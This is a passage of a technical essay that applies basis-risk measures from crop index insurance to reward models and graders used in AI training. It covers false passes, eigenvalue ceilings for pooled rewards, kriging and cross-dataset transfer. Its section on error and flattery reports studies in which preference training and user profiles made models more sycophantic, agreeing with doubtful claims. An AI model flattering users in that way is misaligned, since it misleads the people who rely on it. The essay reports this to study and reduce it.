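The ratio for the Indian contracts was 1.01, meaning that in years when the crop failed, farmers got back about as much as the premium. Insurance is supposed to pay out several times the premium in terrible years. Morsink and colleagues describe a ratio of 6 as reliable cover and a ratio of 1.1 as poor value for anyone worried about the worst case. The line they fitted to payouts and yields was almost flat, so the payout for a ruined crop was little more than for a normal one.

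The true ratio was probably even lower than 1.01, because the yields are averages for whole sub-districts and don't show when one farmer's field failed in a year when the neighbours did well. The 1.01 figure is an upper limit unless farmers share such losses with one another.

### The same sums for an invented grader

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 attempts at tasks like the date function, runs the unit tests on each, and pays experienced programmers to judge which attempts are actually good. The figures in this example are invented.

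| | Fails the tests | Passes the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good output | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Bad output | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Total | 370 | 630 | 1,000 |

The false-pass rate is 60/400 = 15% and the false-fail rate is 30/600 = 5%, so J is 0.80. In Clarke's symbols, p is 0.40, q is 0.37 and r is 0.06. An uninformative grader with the same p and q would have a much higher r, 0.252.

Of the 630 outputs that passed, 60 are bad, so the chance that a rewarded output is bad is 9.5%. Unlike the 15% chance that a bad output gets the reward, this figure depends heavily on how good the policy is. If the developer moves to harder tasks, where only 100 of 1,000 attempts are good, and the grader's error rates stay the same, then 95 good outputs and 135 bad ones will pass, and 59% of the rewards will go to bad work.

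Relative residual variance describes the whole gap in one number. It is the variance of outcome minus score, divided by the variance of the outcome. With outcomes and scores again counted as 1 or 0, outcome minus score is −1 for the 60 false passes, +1 for the 30 false fails and 0 for the other 910. Its average is −0.03 and the average of its square is 0.09, so its variance is 0.09 − 0.03² = 0.0891. Since 60% of the outcomes are 1, their variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The ratio is 0.0891/0.24, or about 0.37.

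A perfect score would give 0, and a useless score that never changed would give 1. The measure can go above 1. Coding the Indian payouts and bad years as ones and zeros in the same way gives about 4.7, mostly because of the 801 payouts in good years. If every payout had been as large as a full loss, the farmers' finances would have varied more with the insurance than without it. An index can therefore satisfy Clarke's condition and still be a terrible hedge when its payouts are that large.

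Estimates like these are imprecise without many bad outputs. With 400 bad outputs, the standard error of the 15% false-pass rate is about 1.8 percentage points. With 40, it would be 5.6 points, and the developer couldn't confidently rule out a true rate of 5% or 25%.

Real graders vary widely in accuracy. On 500 mathematics problems reported by Gupta and Joshi, a checker that compared answers using fixed rules failed 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model acting as judge failed 16.2% of the correct answers and passed 33.6% of the wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. Judges can also be too strict. *PROBE* (2026), a paper on checking whether AI agents follow their operators' policies, compares a judging model that supplied part of the training reward with the agreed verdict of two human annotators on 207 cases. The judge reported a violation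 in 159 of them. For one policy that the researchers rated critical, all of its reports were wrong, and for another only 18% were right.

### Why correlation hides the worst errors

In *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance*, Maier and Scherer (2025) collect the measures of basis risk that other researchers have used. Four of them carry over easily to graders.

Mean squared error, the average squared difference between outcome and score, is 0.09 in the invented example. Relative residual variance is similar but ignores any constant difference. If a grader scores every output 0.2 too high, its mean squared error is 0.04 but its relative residual variance is 0. A training method that subtracts the average score from each attempt removes that 0.2, so relative residual variance is the better guide for training. Mean squared error is better when the developer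 uses the score directly, for example to decide whether a model is good enough to release.

Both measures treat a false pass and a false fail as equally bad, whereas weighted error costs let the developer treat one as worse. The developer assigns a weight to each cell of the two-by-two table, multiplies it by the probability of that cell and adds up the results. Asymmetric penalties extend this idea to losses and scores that come in degrees. They penalize an underpayment more than an overpayment of the same size, and the penalty usually grows faster than the underpayment. In Maier and Scherer's own version, the analyst multiplies the gap by a weight, α for underpayment and 1 − α for overpayment, and then squares the result. An α of 0.75 makes an underpayment count nine times as much as an equal overpayment. When scores and outcomes can only be 0 or 1, every error has the same size, so this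 penalty becomes a weighted error cost.

The choice matters when a developer has to pick between graders. Suppose grader A is the one above, and grader B makes the same total number of mistakes on the same outputs, but with the counts of the two kinds swapped.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| False passes | 60 of 400 | 30 of 400 |
| False fails | 30 of 600 | 60 of 600 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | 0.09 |
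| Relative residual variance | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correlation of score and outcome | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Share of passes that are bad | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Cost per output, if a false pass costs 10 and a false fail costs 1 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Grader B lets through half as many bad outputs, but the correlation hardly changes. This is why Morsink and colleagues reject the usual correlation coefficient. It gives equal weight to downside and upside basis risk, although only the downside can leave a farmer destitute.

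Maier and Scherer add that two highly correlated quantities can still be far apart, particularly when losses are large, because a high correlation shows only that they move together along a straight line. A contract that always pays half the loss has a perfect correlation with the loss, but it leaves a farmer $50 short after a $100 loss and $50,000 short after a $100,000 loss. This objection is weaker in training, where the comparison between attempts at the same request matters more than the scale of the scores.

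Correlation also doesn't reflect which bad outputs pass. Suppose 40 of the 400 bad outputs are much worse than the rest because they silently swap the day and the month in a user's records. Grader A's 60 false passes could include none of these outputs or 30 of them, and the correlation would be 0.81 either way. If they include 30, the grader refuses only 25% of the worst outputs, compared with 37% of outputs in general. The ratio of these two rates is 0.68, a rough counterpart of the catastrophic performance ratio. A value below 1 means the grader refuses the worst outputs less often than outputs in general.

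Pooling different tasks can also mislead. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Its overall error rate would be a poor estimate of its error rate on the hard problems, where a policy still has the most to learn.

### Whether accurate graders train better models

All of these measures describe a grader on a fixed set of outputs, but the developer cares about the policy that training produces. Researchers can check how well the measures predict the results of training by measuring the accuracy of a range of reward models, training the same policy with each one and comparing the resulting policies.

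Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, ran one of the larger tests. Their benchmark mostly requires a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. They first used 113 reward models only to select answers. A fixed model wrote 16 answers to each question, and they kept the one each reward model scored highest. Accuracy on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. When they then trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, this relationship mostly disappeared. The least accurate reward models did produce worse policies, but those with accuracies from 49.8% to 68.5% led to similar results. Some of the top-scoring reward models produced poor policies because their developers had built them from a different line of models than the policy.

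Later studies have mostly found weak relationships too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations between 0.22 and 0.38 on three benchmarks. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes. The largest trained the best policy for chat, but a higher benchmark score did not reliably mean a better policy.

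Part of the problem is that a general benchmark may test the wrong things. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared 17 reward models on multilingual tasks. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained policies' quality, while accuracy on a benchmark aimed at cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *R-Align* reports correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 for a measure that also checks whether the reasoning behind the reward model's verdict is sound. That is a large improvement, but the comparison includes reward models that the same researchers designed to reason well, so it needs repeating on other researchers' models.

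Shang and colleagues' deeper explanation is that accuracy counts every mistake equally, even though some mistakes affect training much more than others. A mistake about an output that the policy almost never produces has almost no effect. A mistake about which of two poor outputs is worse usually has almost no effect either, because both score below average and training makes both less likely. Some mistakes help. In one of their simulations, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and everything else −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer, training on the true values makes it stall there. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer at −1 moves the policy straight to the best one.

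They used this reasoning to build a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes likely to be harmless. It usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4. All of their correlations used another reward model in place of the truth, so they measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

A grader can also be accurate on a test set yet provide little useful signal for training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge with 8 billion parameters that did well on a fixed test set but gave nearly the same high score to all four attempts in each sampled group. Training subtracts the group's average score, which leaves little difference between better and worse attempts. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters varied its scores more and trained the best policy in the comparison. The paper examines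 only eight groups per judge, so the difference in score variation is a plausible but unproven explanation for this result.

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) show that equally accurate judges can produce very different training results. They trained small policy models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of judging models, and measured how well each judge agreed with three leading AI models. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had about the same agreement score, 0.76 out of 1. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies, but training with Qwen3 8B left a policy that had started as a copy of the judge worse than before training. Agreement was still somewhat useful for spotting very weak judges, since the judge with the lowest score they discuss, 0.54, seriously harmed the smallest policy.

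The reference judges are also AI models. Two human experts checked 50 verdicts from one of them and found no errors, but a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would have about an 8% chance of passing that check. The reference judges also graded the trained policies, so any bias they share would affect both sides of the comparison.

The evidence supports using accuracy to reject bad graders, but not to rank good ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while those at 92% or more improved it. When choosing between graders that are accurate enough, a developer will learn more from a short training run with each, followed by a trusted judgement of the resulting policies' outputs, than from comparing the graders' accuracy. Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring false passes and false fails separately, on the policy's own outputs, at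 the start and end of training.

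## Separating what no single reward can capture from what a better one could

The measures described so far assume that each output has one correct verdict. That assumption suits a date function better than a chatbot's reply to someone in mourning, where one reader wants religious comfort and another would rather not have it. A single reward model for both readers will leave some gap, however good it is. A developer who finds a large gap needs to know how much of it a better reward would remove, and how much will remain until the two readers get separate rewards.

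Crop insurers face this problem when one index covers a whole district whose fields do well and badly in different years. Stigler and Lobell (2021), in *Optimal index insurance and basis risk decomposition*, worked out how to separate the two parts. They start from R-squared, the square of the correlation between the index and one field's harvest. It is the share of the field's year-to-year variation that the index can offset if the farmer buys the right amount of cover. That amount is the hedge ratio, the covariance of harvest and index divided by the variance of the index. They then average R-squared over all the fields in a zone, the area that shares one index:

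total basis risk = 1 − average R-squared of the index in use

zonal risk = 1 − average R-squared of the best possible single index

design risk = total basis risk − zonal risk

A better index reduces design risk, but only redrawing the zone reduces zonal risk. An insurer with a good index in a badly drawn zone would waste money looking for a better index.

### The best single index

The average harvest of a few fields can be a better index than the average of the whole zone, which seems the natural choice and which some earlier researchers assumed was best. Stigler and Lobell tested this on a zone of 200 fields. They picked 10 fields at random, used their average as the index for all 200, and repeated this many times. About half of these indices did better than the full average. If the full average were the best index, the ones that beat it would have negative design risk, which makes no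 sense.

The full average does worse than the best index because the fields that vary most dominate it, and because it gives fields that have little in common with their neighbours as much weight as the rest. The best index puts every field on the same scale, then gives more weight to fields that tend to vary with the others.

The split holds for a group as a whole, not for each member. A farmer's own harvest would be a perfect index for that farmer, so some index always beats the group's best one for any given field, and that farmer's design risk would again be negative.

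An insurer doesn't have to build the best index to find out how good it would be. Stigler and Lobell proved that

highest possible average R-squared = largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix / sum of all its eigenvalues

The correlation matrix is a table of the correlations between every pair of fields. Rescaling each field's harvests to a variance of 1 gives the 100 fields a total variance of 100. The largest eigenvalue is the most of this total that a single pattern of good and bad years can account for. The next eigenvalue is the most that a second pattern, uncorrelated with the first, can add, and so on until the eigenvalues add up to 100. The ceiling is 100% if all the fields rise and fall together, because the first pattern then accounts for everything, and 1% if no two fields are correlated, because every eigenvalue is then 1.

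Any index made from the fields' harvests is a mixture of these patterns. Its average R-squared is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, divided by the number of fields. The weighted average can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, so the best index consists of the first pattern alone.

### Maize in Kenya

Stigler and Lobell applied the formula to satellite estimates of Kenyan maize harvests from 2016 to 2019. In each of 798 wards, the country's smallest administrative areas, they picked 200 small squares of maize and treated each as a field. This gave them 159,600 simulated fields.

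| Area sharing one index | Number of zones | Ceiling (best average R-squared) | Zonal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 1 | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| County | 32 | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Sub-county | 182 | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Ward | 798 | 52.2% | 47.8% |

Replacing one national index with 798 local ones removes only 11 points of zonal risk. Even circles with a radius of 250 metres around each field leave about 40%, so neighbouring farmers evidently have good and bad years at different times.

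Stigler and Lobell also checked how close real indices come to the ward ceiling of 52.2%. The ward's average harvest reached 50.9%, so its design risk is just over one point. Indices of rainfall, temperature, soil moisture and vegetation greenness reached 10% to 12%, which leaves about 40 points of design risk. They conclude that Kenya should insure farmers on the measured average harvest of their area.

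Four years of data limit what these figures show. Subtracting each field's average from four harvests leaves only three independent patterns, so the largest eigenvalue must be at least a third of the total, and even fields with nothing in common would appear to have a ceiling of at least 33%. The national ceiling is only eight points above that minimum, and the true ceilings are probably lower than the table suggests. The weather result of 11% is also suspiciously low, because with four harvests, a list of random numbers would on average explain about a third of a field's variation by chance. Measured harvests probably do beat weather, since they also reflect pests and farming methods, but the 40-point difference is not very reliable.

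Satellite errors have the opposite effect, because errors that vary from field to field make fields look less alike than they are. Using ward averages, Stigler and Lobell compared the satellite results with harvests that people had cut and weighed. The ceilings from the two sources differed by up to 11 points, with the satellite ceiling sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

*On the benefits of index insurance in US agriculture* (Stigler and Lobell, 2021) uses a longer record, with 20 years of satellite estimates for about 1.8 million fields in 600 US counties. Zonal risk for American maize is close to 25%, even though an average county is 17 times the size of a Kenyan ward. This estimate is the firmer of the two because 20 years of data force the ceiling up to only about 5%.

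Like correlation, R-squared gives no extra weight to the worst years. Across Kenyan wards, Stigler and Lobell found that it had a correlation of 0.95 with a measure that concentrates on poor harvests and 0.84 with an estimate of how much the insurance benefits farmers. R-squared therefore ranks those wards well enough, but it may not rank graders equally well.

### One reward for three groups

For a reward model, raters correspond to fields and outputs to years, so the correlation matrix shows how similarly raters score the same outputs.

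Suppose a reward model serves three groups of equal size, and the members of each group agree with one another. The ratings of groups A and B correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.2 with the ratings of group C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 1.89, 0.91 and 0.20, which add up to 3, so a single reward can explain at most 1.89/3 = 63% of the variation in ratings. If the reward in use explains 50%, then 63 − 50 = 13 points are design risk, which better data or a better model could remove. The other 37 points are zonal risk.

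Suppose instead that A and B share one reward and C has its own. The correlation matrix for two groups with a correlation of 0.8 has eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, so the best reward for A and B explains 90% of each group's ratings. C's reward can explain all of C's ratings. The average ceiling rises to (90 + 90 + 100)/3, or about 93%, and zonal risk falls from 37 points to 7.

These averages hide how unevenly a single reward treats the groups.

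| Reward | Explained for A and B | Explained for C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reward | 86% | 17% | 63% |
| Plain average of the three groups' ratings | 74% | 36% | 61% |
| Single reward that fits all three equally | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| One reward for A and B, another for C | 90% | 100% | 93% |

The best single reward nearly ignores C, because agreeing with two similar groups raises the average more than agreeing with one unusual group. A developer who chooses the equal reward gives up about 6 points of average fit, and the formula counts that loss as design risk even though it was deliberate. The ceiling can help a developer decide where to direct effort, but not whom the reward should serve. Stigler and Lobell don't recommend using their optimal index in practice either, partly because it can give some fields a negative weight.

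The formula can also overstate how well a reward can work. If two groups have exactly opposite tastes, their ratings have a correlation of −1. Each group's ratings then predict the other's perfectly, so the formula gives a ceiling of 100%. A farmer whose harvest moved against the index could in principle take the other side of the contract, but training pushes the same score up for everybody, so a reward that matches one group's tastes is the worst possible reward for the other.

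### How much raters disagree

Calculating the ceiling for real raters requires many people to rate the same outputs. PRISM, a widely used collection of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries, can't be used for this because participants wrote their own requests and so rated different outputs. The available evidence on disagreement is therefore less direct.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three datasets. In one, people chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The five busiest raters were not unanimous on 49% of the pairs, but the majority's choice still matched each rater's choice 81% to 87% of the time. In a second dataset, with eight simulated users, the majority's choice matched one user's 93% of the time and another's only 33%, so a reward trained on the majority's choices would usually go against the second user's preferences.

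Some of this disagreement is noise, because people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. Suppose each person has a fixed preference and accidentally picks the wrong answer with the same probability each time. A repeat rate of 68% then means that people pick the answer they prefer 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical tastes would choose differently on about a third of the pairs, and even a perfect personal reward would predict only 80% of choices. The sample is small, with a standard error of about 5 points on the 68%, but an analyst who treated all disagreement as zonal risk would still overestimate that risk.

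Dong and colleagues use the same reasoning to define the room for personalisation as the gap between the accuracy of one pooled reward model and the consistency of individual users. This gap is small for the Reddit summaries, where most of the methods they tested performed about equally well.

Datasets can also hide disagreement. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and their choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers matched only 41% of the human preferences. Developers usually collect preferences by sampling several answers from such models and asking people to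 choose. Only about 15% of the sets of four answers included any that leaned towards tradition. In the other sets, a rater who wanted such an answer could not choose one, and would look much like everyone else in the data.

Zhang and colleagues raised the figure from 15% to 60% by asking one model to write four answers that represent diverse values. They then used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. When a developer estimates zonal risk from ordinary preference data, the limited range of answers is likely to push the estimate down, and the noise is likely to push it up.

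A pooled score can't by itself distinguish an even split in preferences from general indifference. Two separate rewards would help a great deal if people were split, but would achieve nothing if they were indifferent. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that such a score can't distinguish full agreement from an even split. That overstates the case, since under the Bradley–Terry formula a unanimous choice produces a large difference in scores and an even split produces none.

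### Rewards for groups and for individuals

Developers can divide raters in several ways. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes separate reward models for seven countries, trained on PRISM. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys other methods, which describe each user by a few numbers estimated from a handful of choices. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses the mathematics behind the eigenvalue ceiling to break preferences down into uncorrelated patterns that a developer can recombine for each user. This method produces thousands of patterns, and some of the later ones may be noise.

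Countries and age groups are convenient but probably poor zones. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a personal slope and offset for each of 1,394 PRISM raters to convert a shared reward into that person's ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, then tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained the differences between people. Only gender's effect on the offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. The slopes and offsets reflect how people use the scale more than what they like, but the result suggests that demographic boundaries can be as arbitrary as ward boundaries are for maize.

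The personal slopes and offsets reduced the typical error in predicting a rating by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Raj's slope is a hedge ratio for one person. It can't reduce zonal risk, because R-squared is already calculated as if each member used the best hedge ratio. So the reward model predicted 68.3% of choices correctly both with and without the personal adjustment.

Rewards that differ in substance have brought mixed gains. The best of the eight methods Dong and colleagues compared learned from all users together while keeping a separate description of each. It did up to 6% better than training a separate reward model for every user, but separate models protected the simulated user with unusual tastes more fully. With real people the gains look smaller. Raj's pooled reward model predicted 64.0% of choices by PRISM participants it had not seen in training. *P-GenRM* (2026), which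 sorts users into learned types, reports 65.3% on PRISM, with nearly the same accuracy when small groups count as much as large ones. The two tests differ, so the 1.3-point difference is only a rough guide.

In the most direct test, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model had been trained on everyone's PRISM choices, and another also adapted to each participant's own choices. Both learned directly from the choices, without a separate reward model. The third was an ordinary model, and the fourth had only a written description of the user. Participants preferred both trained models to the other two, but the personalized model was barely better than the one trained only on the pooled choices.

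This could mean that zonal risk is small in everyday conversation, but there are other explanations. Zhang and colleagues showed that PRISM's answers are too similar for standard training methods to learn some major differences in values, so the personal model may have had little to learn from. Kirk and colleagues also point out that people with different tastes ask different questions. Unlike a rainfall index, which has one value for the whole zone, a pooled model can respond differently to religious and secular questions, and so capture some of the differences that separate rewards would.

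### Error and flattery

The eigenvalue formula treats every rating as part of the intended outcome. If group C rates outputs differently because its members hold a false belief about medicine, a separate reward for C will fit their ratings better by rewarding answers that repeat the belief. The formula will then show lower zonal risk even though the answers have become worse. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that disagreement can come from ambiguous questions and differing values as well as from mistakes, and a correlation matrix doesn't show which of these is the cause.

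There is some evidence of such harm. When Dong and colleagues adapted a reward model to individual simulated users who disagreed strongly, its scores on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. The scores stayed about the same when the model was adapted to Reddit raters. Kirk and colleagues found that training on preferences made models more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People liked this in a short test, though it may not be good for them in the long run. This happened with both the pooled model and the personal one, so keeping a single reward doesn't prevent flattery.

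Several other studies gave models information about the user without changing the reward, so they are weaker evidence about group-specific rewards. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on messages that invited the model to agree with a doubtful claim. Putting a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more agreement, and *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes models answering factual questions to fit a user's history instead of the truth. However, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that on philosophy questions with known answers, personalisation did not significantly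 change how often eight of nine models accepted a user's wrong answer, and the ninth accepted fewer.

The choice of raters may matter more than the number of rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also checked existing preference data for a bias towards answers that validate the user. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment leaned against it by 2.3 points. A reward fitted to the Chatbot Arena preferences would teach a policy to flatter users when they need correcting.

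A sensible compromise is to split the reward only where the developer would accept either group's answer as good, as with tone or religious comfort, and to keep a common standard for facts and safety. Very small groups also make the reward easier to influence. Stigler and Lobell warn that smaller insurance zones reduce zonal risk but bring back moral hazard, because a farmer whose field makes up much of the zone can influence the index by farming carelessly. Similarly, when a reward comes from one person's approval, a policy can raise its score by winning over that person, and no other rater's judgement counts against it.

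## Rewards fitted in one setting and used in another

Even a reward that fits its raters' judgments perfectly can be wrong about kinds of output they never judged, which is a form of spatial basis risk. An insurer can't remove the distance between a weather station and a farm, but it can estimate how often that distance will lead to a wrong payment.

### Neighbouring stations

The simplest way to estimate basis risk is to compare what the same contract would have paid at two weather stations, one of which represents the farm. Norton, Turvey and Osgood (2013), in *Quantifying spatial basis risk for weather index insurance*, made such comparisons and checked whether distance and differences in altitude, latitude and longitude explained the results. These factors predicted payouts poorly, and the best predictor of the payout at one place was the payout at a nearby place. However, altitude mattered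 for heat contracts, and rain payouts diverged more at greater distances.

One reason may be that the effect of a given distance depends on the size of the storm. Gao, Yang and Liu (2024), in *Managing Basis Risks in Weather Parametric Insurance*, simulated circular weather events that could hit the insured property, the weather station, both or neither. Basis risk increased with the distance between property and station up to about 0.85 times the event's radius. Beyond that it fell, presumably because events that small relative to the distance rarely hit either place.

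A weather station can miss a storm that hits a nearby farm, and it is more likely to miss a small storm than a large one. If storms are equally likely to be centred anywhere, a station 20 km from a farm misses 61% of the storms with a 20 km radius that hit the farm, but only 13% of those with a 100 km radius.

### Simulating rain in Uruguay

Real records contain too few extreme events, so Ceballos (2017), in *Demand and Design Considerations for Smallholder Farmers’ Weather Index Insurance Products*, simulated thousands of summers for a contract sold to vegetable growers in Uruguay. The contract paid a fixed amount if the wettest ten days of a month brought more rain than an agreed trigger.

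The simulation covers one farm and its rain gauge at a time. For each day, it first draws whether it rains at each place, with odds that depend on whether it rained there the day before. It then draws an amount for each place that has rain. The two amounts are linked, and more tightly for very heavy rain, because a big storm tends to soak both places. Ceballos fitted the model to 30 years of national records and a dense network of 34 gauges, then simulated 5,000 summers at each of 700 points. For each point, Ceballos took the summers when rain at the farm exceeded the trigger and calculated the share in which the gauge stayed below it.

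The insurance generally failed in one to five of every ten critical losses, depending on the farm's location, and in extreme cases in eight. If the farm and the gauge had the same typical rainfall, the failure rate was about 10% when they were 1 km apart, 30% at 20 km and 40% at 50 to 60 km, so it rose fastest over the first few kilometres. Farmers in the region expected rainfall to vary over much shorter distances than it did.

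Local rainfall could matter as much as distance. The gauge at Carrasco airport, near Montevideo, tends to record less rain than falls on the farmland inland, and this almost doubled the failure rate for farms that relied on the gauge.

Ceballos also applied Clarke's condition for a useful index. The probability of a loss without a payout was 36% of what an unrelated index would give at the median point and 79% at the worst, so every farm's index contained some information. But the simulation treats heavy rain at the farm as the loss itself and leaves out every other source of basis risk, so the true failure rates are probably higher.

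### Kriging

Kriging predicts the value at a place without a station and also gives the uncertainty of the prediction. It is named after Krige, who used the idea in 1951 to value South African mines. Guo and Li (2023), in *Kriging Methods for Modelling Spatial Basis Risk in Weather Index Insurances*, describe the ordinary version, in which the analyst

1. collects readings from the stations around the target;
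2. calculates how strongly readings at different distances vary together, and fits a curve that falls as distance grows;
3. uses the curve to give each station a weight, choosing weights that add up to 1 and make the expected squared error as small as possible;
4. multiplies each reading by its weight and adds up the results;
5. reports the expected squared error that remains, called the kriging variance.

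Nearby stations usually get the most weight. Two stations side by side have to share theirs, because the second adds little information.

Suppose rainfall has a standard deviation of 10 mm, and the covariance between two places h kilometres apart is

100 × [1 − 1.5 × (h/100) + 0.5 × (h/100)³]

up to 100 km, and zero beyond that. Station A is 10 km west of the farm and station B is 30 km east of it. The formula gives a covariance of 85 between A and the farm, 56 between B and the farm, and 43 between the two stations. The best weights are then 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. If A records 60 mm and B records 40 mm, the prediction for the farm is 55 mm, with a standard error of 4.8 mm. For a farm more than 100 km from both stations, the prediction would be the plain average, 50 mm, with a standard error of 13 mm.

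Guo and Li tested several methods on 138 stations in the central United States by hiding a tenth of the stations at a time and predicting their readings. For daily rain, copying the nearest station gave a typical error of 5.76 mm. An average that gives closer stations more weight reduced this to 4.71 mm, and ordinary kriging did slightly worse, at 4.74 mm. Kriging works best on values that follow a bell curve, whereas daily rain is mostly zeros with a few very large values. Taking the cube root of the rainfall before kriging reduced the error to 4.64 mm, a small improvement on the weighted average.

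Averaging the dry spells at nearby stations predicted the longest dry spell of each year with a typical error of 4.9 days. Predicting each day's rain first and then counting the dry days gave an error of 8.7 days, because one day wrongly predicted as wet can split a dry spell in two.

### What replaces the map

For a reward model, the station is the set of outputs that people or other models judged, and the farm is the set of outputs it has to score. The two can differ in subject, language, task length or the model that wrote the outputs. None of these differences comes in kilometres, so researchers often use an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance between two lists a and b is the cosine distance:

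distance = 1 − (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) measures how far a question is from a training set by averaging its distances to the 100 nearest training questions. The distance between two questions is 0 if the lists of numbers representing them point in the same direction and 1 if the lists are at right angles.

Kriging also works on this kind of map. *ProEval* (2026) uses embeddings and a Gaussian process to estimate how well an AI model will do on inputs without past results. Guo and Li note that this method gives the same form of prediction as kriging. A developer could estimate a grader's mistakes in the same way, with audited outputs as the stations. Most outputs would have no grading mistake, just as most days have no rain, so plain kriging may do no better than a simple average of similar cases. The dry-spell result suggests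 predicting the error rate directly, instead of predicting scores and outcomes separately and then comparing them.

Distance between embeddings is a weaker guide than distance in kilometres, partly because it depends on which model computes the embeddings. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) notes that an embedding's geometry reflects the text its model was trained on, so it used other embeddings to recheck its main finding, that answers from one model resemble each other more than answers from different people do. The finding held in all 13 languages, but with one of the new embeddings it failed in 14 of 299 combinations of model and language. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) had less consistent results when it tested whether the distance between two models' answers was related to how often they failed together. After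 controlling for ability, it found a relationship when using two stronger embeddings but not when using a weaker one.

The more basic problem is that similar texts don't necessarily lead to similar grading errors. Two versions of the date function that differ only in the order of day and month would have almost identical embeddings, even though one is wrong. Distance on a map is useful because storms cover continuous areas, but nobody has shown that a grader's mistakes spread across an embedding that way.

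### Reward models tested on other data

Measuring accuracy in the new setting requires no map. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others. They used three helpfulness and three harmlessness datasets, with two model families. They mainly studied training on labels from a weaker model, but they also trained reward models on the original labels, which shows the effect of changing datasets more cleanly. The table gives the accuracy on helpfulness data of the original-label models built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Guessing would score 50%.

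| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Some test sets are harder than others, so the fair comparison is within each column. On Anthropic Helpful, the reward model trained on HelpSteer3 beat guessing by only about half as much as the one trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. Across all 24 such transfers, accuracy averaged 5.22 points below that of a reward model trained on the target dataset. In Le and colleagues' figures, the average loss was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness.

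The losses also depended on direction. Moving from HelpSteer3 to UltraFeedback lowered scores by 3.8 points, while moving the other way lowered them by 8.1. No single distance between two datasets can explain this difference, because distance is the same in both directions. In one harmlessness test, reward models trained on a different dataset beat those trained on the test's own dataset by about 7 points.

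These losses have more than one cause. The preferred answers in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens, or pieces of words, compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful. GPT-4 also made the judgements in UltraFeedback, while people made those in the other two datasets. Some of the 5.22 points may therefore reflect disagreement between judges over what makes a good answer, more than spatial basis risk. Le and colleagues accept that their experiments can't separate these causes.

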